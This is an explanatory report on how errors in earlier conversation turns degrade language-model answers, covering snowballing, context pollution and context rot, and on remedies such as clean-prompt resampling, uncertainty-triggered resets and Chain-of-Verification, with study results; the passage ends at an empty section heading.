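# Fresh-context checks and context resets as remedies for accumulated errors in language models

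## How earlier turns shape the next answer, and what each remedy removes

Fresh-context checks and context resets are ways to keep a language model's earlier mistakes out of its later answers. In a fresh-context check, someone gives the model a question, a claim or a finished piece of work in a new call that includes only what they choose to carry over from the earlier conversation. In a context reset, they discard the conversation history and continue in a new context. Many chatbot users already do this without having a name for it. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) opens with a common example in which a model keeps offering the same failed fix for a bug, even after the user pastes the error message back in, and then a new session produces a different solution that works.

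Starting a new session can affect a chatbot's answers because of how it produces text. A language model is a program that computes, from a stretch of text, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model keeps nothing between answers, so when a user sends a fifth message, the chat software also sends the first four and all the replies, and the model processes everything as one document. This document, called the context, contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier messages, and the output of any tools it has run, such as a web search. Each message from the user is a user turn, and each message from the model is an assistant turn. A session, or chat, is a series of turns that share one history. A new session starts with an empty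 history, though some products copy stored notes about the user into it.

So each answer is a draw from a conditional distribution,

$$\text{answer} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \text{instructions},\ \text{user turns},\ \text{assistant turns}),$$

with any tool outputs to the right of the bar as well. The last term is the troublesome one. Assistant turns are the model's own output coming back as input, and nothing in the formula marks them as doubtful: a wrong date in an earlier reply conditions the next answer just as a right one would. Nam and colleagues have a compact notation for the comparison. An answer to the prompt $x$ alone is $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$; an answer to the same prompt with extra context $c$, which may include the model's earlier replies, is $y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)$. If $y'$ tends to be worse than $y$, the history has done damage. All the remedies change what stands to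 the right of the bar and leave the model alone.

### Snowballing inside one answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would support a wrong answer with claims that the same models labeled false when asked about them separately. To measure this, they built three sets of 500 yes/no questions. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, chosen so that a wrong answer would need an invented fact to support it.

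In one set of questions, the model has to say whether a number is prime. The numbers are all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that answers no has to make up factors. In another set, it has to say whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Nobody did, so a model that answers yes has to name someone who doesn't fit. In the last set, each question lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the model has to say whether a route connects two of them. No route does, so a model that answers yes has to use a flight that isn't on the list.

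ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began their answers with yes or no. Averaged over the three question sets, ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false supporting claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%. For example, GPT-4 had answered that 10733 is composite because it equals 3 × 3577, but in a new session it answered that 10733 is not divisible by 3. It had also given John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately where he studied, it named Bowdoin College.

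The mechanism is visible in the probability of a single answer. A model writes an answer $y$ token by token, so given a context $s$

$$P(y \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, s),$$

and every token depends on the tokens already written as well as on the context. Testing for primes or tracing a route takes several steps of work, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that a transformer (the standard architecture for these models) cannot do that work in the single step before its first word. The opening "No" is therefore close to a guess. Once it is on the page, the likeliest continuation is a justification of it. They also suspect "exposure bias": in training, models only continue text that other people wrote, and in use they have to continue their own. Their experiments do not test either explanation directly. Telling the models to think step by step did cut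 the error rates to about 9% and 4%, which fits the first one, but roughly 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a claim that it would reject on its own.

ChatGPT's headline average combines 97% on flights with only 37% on primes, where it accepted most of its incorrect factorisations. The average also contains a small error, because the senator count, 98 of 153, is 64% rather than the printed 68.6%. The correct average is nearer 66%. Both models' headline percentages count only false claims, so they don't measure how often a separate question would make the model reject a true one. The evidence comes from only two models from 2023, answering questions in English.

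Still, the gap was a reason to try checking claims in a separate call. If the models had simply lacked the knowledge, they would have repeated the error in the new session. This sometimes happened, as when GPT-4 said that Senator Willis Smith attended Dartmouth College, which he did not, and confirmed it when asked again. In most cases, though, the same model judged the claim correctly when its wrong answer was no longer in the context. Part of the gap arises only because "is 10733 divisible by 3?" is an easier question than "is 10733 prime?", but that also favors separate checks. Asking about a claim in a call that leaves out the answer it supports gives the model an easier question and no earlier "No" to stay consistent with.

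### Three causes of decline in long conversations

Later work extends the term snowballing from single answers to whole conversations. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, treats the earlier questions and answers as part of the context and defines snowballing as error that grows over turns, $\mathbb{E}[\lVert\epsilon_{k+1}\rVert] > \mathbb{E}[\lVert\epsilon_k\rVert]$, where $\epsilon_k$ is the error at turn $k$. This is looser than the 2023 idea, because the inequality could hold even if errors grew for reasons unconnected with earlier errors. In this report, snowballing keeps its causal sense, in which an early mistake leads the model to further mistakes that it would not otherwise make. At least three separate things can make a long conversation go wrong, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

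**The model's own earlier errors.** Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger the share, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, even for very large models. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong draft solutions and told them to verify the drafts first. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models still lost around 10 to 20%. Frontier models lost less. On hard problems from one 2025 contest, a single wrong draft took GPT-5 from 87.5% to 81.7%, and on the previous year's contest it made almost no difference. Labelling the draft as wrong did not eliminate the loss. The two findings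 may not conflict, since Sinha's thinking models never referred back to their old answers, whereas Cheng's prompts required models to read the drafts. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the assistant turns of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy on spatial reasoning fell by 37% on average, even though some of the planted answers were random integers.

An earlier reply can introduce problems into a later one whether or not it contained an error itself. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call this context pollution in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for mapping complex data into few dimensions, and later writes "use t-SNE instead", naming a rival method. The model copies a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it is a bug. They sort such cases into five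 types: old assumptions overriding a new instruction (the most common), reused code, repeated false facts, repeated habits of reasoning, and misapplied formulas. Another language model classified the cases and found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. This figure is rough because the researchers reviewed only a subset by hand.

Pollution and snowballing overlap, but a false citation that turns up again three turns later is pollution, while a new false claim that the model makes to fit the citation is snowballing. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found pollution in recent frontier models, with 3 to 20% of the incorrect references from a first reply reappearing later. Answers often get worse over a long chat, but not always. In coding conversations, the same study found that invented functions and packages became rarer over successive turns, apparently because the requests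 narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function".

**Context rot** is loss of accuracy as the context grows, whatever the context contains. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, held the task fixed and varied only the amount of text around it, for instance by hiding one relevant sentence in more and more unrelated prose. All 18 models became less reliable, even at copying out a series of repeated words, so a conversation with no mistakes can still suffer from context rot. Chroma also found that distractors, passages on the same topic as the question that do not quite answer it, do extra harm. A superseded answer in a chat history closely resembles a distractor, so in practice length and pollution probably compound each other. However, the pollution that Huang and colleagues retested disappeared when they replaced the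 old replies with filler of equal length.

**Information the user has not yet given.** Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models averaged about 90% with the whole instruction up front and 65% with the pieces, and the drop appeared even in conversations of two turns, where length can hardly be the culprit. One of their problems has Jay making 20 snowballs an hour and wanting 60. A model that answers at that point will calculate three hours. The user then adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which brings the net rate down to 12 an hour and the answer up to five hours. By now "three hours" is sitting in the context as an assistant turn, and the models tended to lean on such attempts instead of starting over. The original fault was answering too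 early; after that, the guess acts like any other earlier error. (Confusingly, they use "snowball" as the label for a different set-up, in which the user restates everything so far at each turn.)

### What the next call sees

An invented example shows what each remedy removes. In turn 1, a user pastes in notes on a town bridge that opened in 1923 and asks for a summary. The model's summary in turn 2 gives the year as 1932. The user then asks for three photo captions in British spelling (turn 3), and the model supplies them with no dates (turn 4). When the user asks in turn 5 when the centenary falls, the model relies on the wrong date and answers 2032 in turn 6, although the centenary was in 2023. This is snowballing, because the model calculated a new wrong year from the old one, whereas just repeating 1932 would have been pollution.

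A user who suspects an error and wants to try again has several options. Resampling means drawing a new answer to the same question instead of continuing from the old one. Here, the new answer is drawn from a consolidated prompt, a single message that restates everything the user has said. A verifier call is a separate model call whose only task is to check something. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter text, usually written by a model, and the work continues from that text. After a full reset, the user may supply a handoff note, a short text that carries goals, facts and progress into the new session.

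| Remedy | What the next call still sees | What it no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| None: asking again in the same chat | All six turns, including 1932 and 2032 | Nothing has gone |
| Resampling from a clean prompt | One message with the notes, the spelling request and the centenary question | Turns 2, 4 and 6: both wrong years, but also the captions |
| Omitting assistant turns | Turns 1, 3 and 5 as the user wrote them, with a placeholder for each reply | The text of turns 2, 4 and 6: both wrong years, and the captions |
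| Removing one faulty turn | Turns 1, 3, 4 and 5: the notes, the captions, the question | Turn 2 with its 1932, and turn 6, which the new answer replaces |
| Separate verifier call | "Did the bridge open in 1932?", plus the notes if someone encloses them | The rest of the conversation, including 2032 |
| Compaction | A short summary of the conversation | The full notes and the exact wording of every turn; 1932 goes only if the summary drops or corrects it |
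| Full reset | The operator's instructions and whatever the user types next, perhaps a handoff note | All six turns: both wrong years, the notes, the captions, the spelling request |

Removing turn 2 is enough here only because the captions contain no date. If one of them had repeated 1932, the user would have to find and remove that copy too. Omitting every assistant turn avoids the search but breaks references to earlier replies. If turn 5 had been "shorten your second caption", the model would have had no caption to shorten. Huang and colleagues also describe two less drastic versions. One keeps only the latest exchange, here turns 3 and 4, which removes both the wrong date and the notes containing the right one. The other replaces each reply with a one-sentence summary, which might keep the wrong year for the bridge's opening.

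Unlike the other remedies, the verifier call still shows the model the suspect year, 1932, but in a question instead of as its own earlier assertion. The call doesn't change the original chat, so a person or program has to carry the verdict back and act on it, or the next turn will go on using that year.

A full reset or compaction shortens the context the most, and deleting a single turn shortens it very little. Deletion can't supply missing information. Removing "three hours" helps Jay only if the new prompt mentions the melting, which is the purpose of a consolidated prompt. None of the remedies in the table corrects a mistake in the user's own material. If the pasted notes had said 1932, every call that kept the notes would have kept the error. Nam and colleagues found that wrong answers from the user were about as harmful as wrong answers in the model's earlier turns, lowering spatial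 reasoning scores by 39% and 37% respectively.

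## Answering again from a clean prompt

When a conversation has gone wrong, the user can restate the whole request in one message and send it to the model without the old conversation. The procedure has four steps, the last of them optional:

1. Go back through the conversation and collect the user's requests, facts and corrections. Where the user changed something, keep only the latest version.
2. Write these up as one consolidated prompt. If the request refers to part of an earlier reply, such as a caption to shorten, paste in that part. Leave out the failed answer, because Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft can do harm even with a label that calls it wrong.
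3. Send the prompt in a new session.
4. Draw several answers this way and take the most common one.

In the case of Jay's snowballs, the model would learn about the melting before it calculates anything, and "three hours" would appear nowhere.

Users can write the prompt by hand or have a model write it. Using a model is less work, but if it drafts the prompt inside the old chat, its earlier mistakes are still in context, and it may list one of its own assumptions as a user requirement. Giving only the user's messages to a separate call avoids this problem, but any references in them to earlier replies then point to missing text.

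### One message against many

The main evidence for complete prompts comes from the experiment that includes Jay's problem. Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. A model cut each instruction into pieces called shards, and the researchers reviewed and edited the results. The first shard gives the goal, and each later one adds a single fact.

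They ran every instruction in three conditions. In the full condition, the tested model got the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it got all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, GPT-4o-mini played a user who revealed at most one shard per turn, picking whichever fit the conversation and rewording it. The tested model was not told that more details were coming. With 15 models and ten runs per instruction in each condition, they simulated more than 200,000 conversations.

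The concatenated list is a clean prompt. It also works as a control, because models would do badly on the list too if splitting the instructions had lost information.

Each run $i$ gets a score $S_i$ between 0 and 100. From the $N$ runs of one instruction, Laban and Hayashi calculate three numbers, which they then average over instructions:

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

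$\bar{P}$ is average performance, $A$ (aptitude) is the score in a good run, and $U$ (unreliability) is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Aptitude and unreliability help show whether trying again is worthwhile. In the paper's example, a model averages 60% over ten instructions. If it always solves six and never solves the other four, aptitude is 60 and unreliability is 0, and retrying a failed instruction gains nothing. If it instead solves each of nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, the average is still 60%, but aptitude and unreliability are both 90, and another attempt at one of those nine will often succeed.

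Every model did worse in the sharded condition on every task, by 39% on average. (This is more than the 28% drop from about 90% to 65% because it averages the percentage losses for each model and task, and some of the largest losses came on tasks where scores were already low.) On the concatenated list, the models kept 95.1% of their full score. In the sharded condition, the models could mostly still do the tasks, but far less reliably. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs.

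In a smaller test, lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 20.2 to 5.8 when it received the concatenated list in a single message. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed at around 30 even with both the model and the simulated user at 0. In practice, outputs still vary slightly at a temperature of 0, and over several turns one different token early on can change the course of the conversation.

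The timing of the first answer also mattered in the code and maths tasks, where conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first offered a solution in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned the models to wait, but it fits the idea that an early guess makes later answers worse. In a seventh task, translating a document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored no lower in the sharded condition. Each turn in that task is a separate job that later turns do not change, so a consolidated prompt has little to repair.

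### How much of the loss comes back

Laban and Hayashi tried two further conditions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in the four tasks with answers that are simply right or wrong. Both leave the old replies in place and repeat the user's words. Recap adds one last message to the sharded conversation, restating everything the user has said, and "snowball", in their sense of the word, does this at every turn. To compare the remedies, take each one's gain over the sharded score and divide it by the whole gap between full and sharded:

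| Condition | What the model reads before its last answer | GPT-4o | Gap recovered | GPT-4o-mini | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction | 93.0 | | 86.8 | |
| Concatenated | One list of all the shards | 90.9 | 94% | 84.4 | 93% |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then one message restating the user's turns | 76.6 | 52% | 66.5 | 44% |
| "Snowball" | A conversation in which each user turn repeats all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 18% | 61.8 | 31% |
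| Sharded | A conversation with at most one new shard per turn | 59.1 | 0% | 50.4 | 0% |

Laban and Hayashi report that the snowball condition recovers 15–20% of the lost performance. That is right for GPT-4o, but in their data GPT-4o-mini recovered nearly a third. For both models, repeating the user's words is much less effective than also removing the model's responses.

The 94% is an upper bound, though, and a real user will often fall short of it. The concatenated prompt consists of shards that researchers had already checked against the original instruction, whereas someone restarting a chat has to remember what they said and notice what they left out. The researchers had also discarded any instruction that scored less than 80% as well in concatenated form as in the original, so part of the high figure comes from selection. The concatenated runs were also separate conversations that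 began with the complete list, so the experiment did not test restarting after a failure.

The scoring, by contrast, favors the sharded conversations. In the four right-or-wrong tasks, a sharded conversation ends in success as soon as any attempt is correct, so a model that answers at every turn gets several tries, compared with one in the concatenated condition. A real user may not know which attempt was correct. The gap would probably be wider if only the last answer counted.

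The 39% was measured only on models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Wrong answers in the history still hurt newer models, as the previous section's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 show, but those studies planted the errors and did not split up the instructions. Huang and colleagues also object that sharding is a narrow model of conversation, because real users change the subject and ask follow-up questions that stand on their own. In the real chats they studied, with models up to GPT-5.2, deleting the whole history and sending only the latest message made answers substantially worse. However, they skipped the laborious step of consolidating the user's earlier turns before deleting them.

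### A clean context or just another try

Restarting after a bad answer removes the old replies, but it also makes the model sample a new answer, which can help on its own. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, whatever the history contains. If someone restarts only after failures, 60% of the restarts will work. They may well credit the clean context, although pressing "regenerate" in the old chat would have worked just as often.

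Retries of failed runs don't inflate the difference between sharded and concatenated scores, because both scores are averages over all runs. But the two conditions also differ in how quickly the information arrives. Recap does give the model another attempt, because it adds a turn. It rescued 43% of failed GPT-4o runs (17.5 points out of 40.9), and some of those would presumably have succeeded with any extra attempt.

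The difference between the recap and concatenated scores comes closest to measuring the effect of the old replies. In both conditions, the model has a complete list of requirements when it answers, but in recap it also has the earlier conversation. Recap scores 14 points lower with GPT-4o and 18 points lower with GPT-4o-mini, even though it counts several attempts. The wording also differs, since recap repeats the simulated user's phrasing and the concatenated list uses the original shards, but this seems unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

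A proper control would take a set of failed conversations and continue each in three ways, with the same number of draws for each and only the new answers counted. Regenerating the last reply in the old chat would measure the effect of a new draw. Adding a recap message to the old chat would measure the further effect of restating the request. Sending the same recap in a new session would measure the further effect of removing the history. The restart results in this section don't include the regeneration condition, so it is unclear how much of a restart's success a simple retry would have achieved.

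### Voting over several draws

If new draws help, a user can take more and go with the majority answer. This works for answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, and it multiplies the compute needed to generate the answer by the number of draws. It only reduces errors that vary between draws.

Suppose that from a clean prompt, a model always gets 20% of questions wrong, and on each of the others it fails 10% of the time. One draw is wrong on

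$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 28\%$$

of questions. With three draws, the majority on one of the easier questions is wrong only if at least two draws are, which has a probability of $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. The overall error is then

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.028 \approx 22\%.$$

Five draws bring it down to 20.7%, and no number of draws will bring it below 20%.

Agreement between the draws is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time on the hard questions, all three draws agree on 78.4% of questions, and about a quarter of those unanimous answers are wrong, which is only slightly below the 28% error rate for a single draw.

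Majority voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three answers is wrong 65% of the time. An earlier mistake in a chat can make the wrong answer the likelier one, which is a reason to vote over answers sampled from a clean prompt rather than replies regenerated in that chat. In a preliminary test on long sums, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

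### Resets triggered by uncertainty

A user has to notice that a conversation has gone wrong before restarting it. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automate the decision with a measure of the model's uncertainty. At each position $i$ in a reply, the model has a probability $P_i(v)$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$. The entropy of that distribution,

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} P_i(v)\log P_i(v),$$

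is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. ERGO averages $H_i$ over the whole reply to get $\bar{H}^{(t)}$ for turn $t$, and resets the conversation when the average jumps by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\bar{H}^{(t)} - \bar{H}^{(t-1)} > \tau.$$

In a reset, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt. A new instance, with no access to the earlier conversation, answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there. Each reset therefore takes two extra calls. Khalid and colleagues chose $\tau$ separately for each model, using the jumps they saw on a small set of maths problems, and kept it fixed for the other tasks.

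They tested five models on five of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, leaving out summarization. GPT-4o averaged 75.6, compared with 51.4 in the sharded condition and 79.2 with the concatenated list. GPT-4o-mini averaged 71.8, compared with 44.3 and 73.8. Across all models, average performance rose by 56.6% relative to the sharded condition, aptitude rose by 24.7% and unreliability fell by 35.3%.

The resets probably did not produce all of GPT-4o's 24-point gain. GPT-4o triggered a reset about once every 51 shards, and a question has about six shards, so on average at most 12% of its questions can have involved a reset. Even if every one of those had gone from certain failure to certain success, the score would have risen by only 12 points. Khalid and colleagues took the scores for the sharded condition from Laban and Hayashi instead of rerunning it. Laban and Hayashi used a later release of GPT-4o,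 ten runs per instruction instead of three, and the full set of questions instead of a sample. Some of the apparent gain may come from these differences.

Their comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that reset about once every five shards, is a better test of the trigger. They compared resets triggered by entropy with resets at random turns and resets after every fifth shard. On the tool-calling task, the entropy trigger gained 12.5 points over the sharded score with 41 resets. Random resets gained 4.5 points and fixed ones 8.5, and both used more resets. So timing seems to matter, although each task had only 50 questions. On database queries, the entropy trigger gained 40 points and fixed resets gained 26, but the entropy trigger used more than twice as many resets.

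More frequent resets don't always help. When Khalid and colleagues lowered Llama's threshold to zero, so that any rise in entropy triggered a rewrite, the gains stayed the same or shrank. Each rewrite can lose details. On the captioning task, where the user's input includes a whole table, Llama scored slightly lower with ERGO than with no resets (12.3 against 13.3), which Khalid and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty rewriting large tables. A consolidated prompt written by a weak model can therefore be much worse than the researchers' list of shards.

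ERGO passes on what the user said. A restart that discards this too can require many more interactions. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play 20 Questions, in which it asks yes/no questions to identify a hidden object. After a wrong first guess, starting again with no information except that the guess was wrong took 41.8 further interactions on average. Keeping the earlier answers and checking or dropping only the suspect interpretations took 8.1. The difference was much smaller in dialogues about bookings, where the model could ask the user for each requirement again. Restarting took 3.17 interactions there, compared with 2.63 for the selective method, and beat every other baseline. Morosini and colleagues did not try a restart that carried the questions and answers over in a consolidated prompt. This would have saved the user from answering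 again and given the model a chance to interpret the same answers correctly.

### Whether reasoning models still need a clean history

The sharded experiments combine two problems, missing information and bad earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues isolate the second with a running-sum task. They give the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a list. In the simplest version, each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to the total. The model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge. They count a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one slip doesn't automatically make every later answer wrong.

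Planting the earlier answers separates the effect of errors from context rot. A drop in accuracy by turn 100 after an entirely correct history is context rot, and any further drop when the history contains errors must come from those errors. Three very large models that answer without reasoning first, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history. On this task, greater size therefore largely eliminated context rot but not the influence of earlier mistakes. Removing the earlier history reduced that influence, while telling the models to check their own answers was not a complete fix.

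Small losses of this kind add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. The length at which it has an even chance of a perfect run is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and only 34 for $p = 0.98$. The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant. If errors in the history lower it, the real length will be shorter still.

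Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the planted errors did not affect the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken a model's tendency to continue text in its existing style. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently.

A reasoning model can ignore its earlier mistakes while adding up numbers, but this result doesn't carry over to all reasoning models or all tasks. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the 15 models in the sharded experiment, and they kept 64% and 61% of their full scores, about the same as the others. Laban and Hayashi point out that these two models' replies were a third longer than those of the other models, and that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. In the running sum, the user's instructions are complete,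 so a reasoning model can do the arithmetic without relying on its old answers. But when Jay's user hasn't yet mentioned the melting, more reasoning can produce a more elaborate wrong answer, which then stays in the chat.

### Training models towards their clean-prompt answers

If a model answers better from a clean prompt, developers can also train it on those better answers so that it needs fewer restarts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* with small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. "Contextual inertia" is their name for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning after new information has made it obsolete. They study conversations in which the user adds information turn by turn, as in the sharded condition, and conversations in which the user starts with wrong details and then corrects them.

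Chen and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to find the cause of each wrong final answer, and it traced 70 to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. This figure needs some care because it rests on another model's judgement, and because they had selected conversations in which the model did well from a consolidated prompt, which already made a fault in the last step less likely. They also had GPT-4o rate how closely each final reply followed the one before. The ratings looked similar whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the models seem to have followed their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound.

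The training method works on the last turn. Write $H$ for the conversation so far and $F$ for a consolidated prompt with the same information. Chen and colleagues keep only those conversations in which the model is right more often from $F$ than from $H$. The model then writes several replies $m$ to $H$, and each gets a reward

$$R = R_v + \alpha R_s, \qquad R_s = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid F,\, m_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/|m|}.$$

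$R_v$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The model writes its reply with the history in view, and $R_s$ measures how probable that reply would be, token by token, for the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ given only the clean prompt. A reply that builds on an obsolete assumption scores low because nothing in $F$ makes that assumption likely. The weight $\alpha$ is small enough that a correct answer counts for more than a high $R_s$.

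After training on maths problems alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored as well in multi-turn maths conversations as it did from a single prompt. Before training, its multi-turn score was 73% of its single-prompt score. On tool calls, which it had not trained on, that figure rose from 37% to 69%. It did not improve on long summaries, although the other three models did.

Much of the improvement comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on $R_v$ alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over the main tests from 54.0 to 65.9, and adding the clean-prompt reward raised it only to 67.6. Qwen3-4B rose from 65.2 to 73.1 with $R_v$ alone and to 78.4 with both rewards, so the clean-prompt reward supplied about 40% of its total gain. The clean-prompt reward may be more valuable when there is no answer key, since a version trained on $R_s$ alone did about as well as the full method.

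The method is limited by the model's accuracy from the clean prompt. If a model always gets a question wrong, even from a complete and well-written prompt, voting cannot correct the answer. This method cannot either, because the model's accuracy from $F$ is no better than from $H$, so the filter drops that conversation from the training data.

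## Checking single claims as separate questions

Answering again from a clean prompt discards the whole reply. If a long reply is mostly sound, a user can keep it and ask about its facts one at a time, each in a verifier call that leaves the reply out. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, made this into a procedure in which one model does all the work:

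1. The model drafts an answer to the user's question.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and plans a list of verification questions about the facts in the draft.
3. It answers the verification questions.
4. It reads the draft again, along with the verification questions and answers, and writes a revised answer.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" uses as its main example a query that ChatGPT got wrong, which asks for politicians born in New York City. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The verification questions ask where each person was born, as in "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model answers each question separately, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg. The revised list keeps Trump, drops the other two and continues with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

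When Dhuliawala and colleagues reworded the original request, ChatGPT listed Clinton and Bloomberg again. Asking for the whole list a second time therefore did not correct the errors, although the model could give the right birthplaces when asked only for those.

### What the model sees when it answers

The variants of the procedure differ mainly in step 3. Write $x$ for the user's question, $d$ for the draft, and $q_i$ and $a_i$ for the verification questions and their answers. In the joint variant, a single call plans the questions and answers them, so the draft is still in context:

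$$a_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\ d,\ q_{\le i},\ a_{<i}).$$

In the two-step variant, a new call gets the list of questions and nothing else from the earlier steps. In the factored variant, each question gets its own call:

$$\text{two-step: } a_i \sim p(\cdot \mid q_1,\dots,q_n,\ a_{<i}), \qquad \text{factored: } a_i \sim p(\cdot \mid q_i).$$

A model tends to repeat what is in its context, which is the reason to remove $d$. In the joint variant, "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" comes after a list of New York-born politicians with her name at the top, which can make "New York" a more likely answer than if the question were asked alone. The factored variant also keeps a wrong answer to one question from influencing the next answer.

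Factor-and-revise also answers the questions in separate calls, then adds a cross-check call for each. The prompt for each cross-check contains one claim from the draft with the matching question and answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. The final call uses these labels.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the variants on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. It had no training in following instructions, so every prompt included a few worked examples. One task asked for people of a given profession born in a given city (56 questions), and a harder one asked for members of a Wikipedia category, such as Mexican animated horror films (55 questions). For these two tasks, precision is the share of names in the answer that are correct. A third task asked for short biographies, which they scored with FActScore, an automatic measure of the share of a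 text's facts that retrieved documents support. The call counts in the table are based on one call per step and $n$ verification questions.

| Variant | What the model sees when it answers a question | Calls | Birthplace lists, precision | Category lists, precision | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | | 1 | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and the earlier questions and answers | 3 | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
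| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | 4 | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | That question only | $n+3$ | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | That question only, with a cross-check afterwards | $2n+3$ | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks and on a fourth, a set of 418 short factual questions. On that set, the combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the joint variant and to 0.48 with the factored one. This was early controlled evidence that a model checks its claims better when it can't see them in its own draft. But on every task except the category lists, the joint variant achieved more than half of the factored variant's gain even though the model could still see the draft. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking narrower questions. Llama answered about 70% of the single questions about its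 birthplace lists correctly, although only 17% of the names on those lists belonged there.

The two-step and factored variants each did best on one of the two list tasks, so separating the questions from each other seems to matter less than removing the draft. With so few questions, differences of a few points may also be due to chance. The largest gain on the biographies, from 63.7 to 71.4, came from the cross-check, which shows the model the draft's claims again, one at a time.

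Checking also removed some correct content. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that tests of revision report how much of the original's supported content remains. On the birthplace lists, the two-step variant cut the wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but also the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score gives about 9.3 correct facts before checking and 8.8 after factor-and-revise, while the incorrect ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

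### Errors of knowledge and errors caused by the draft

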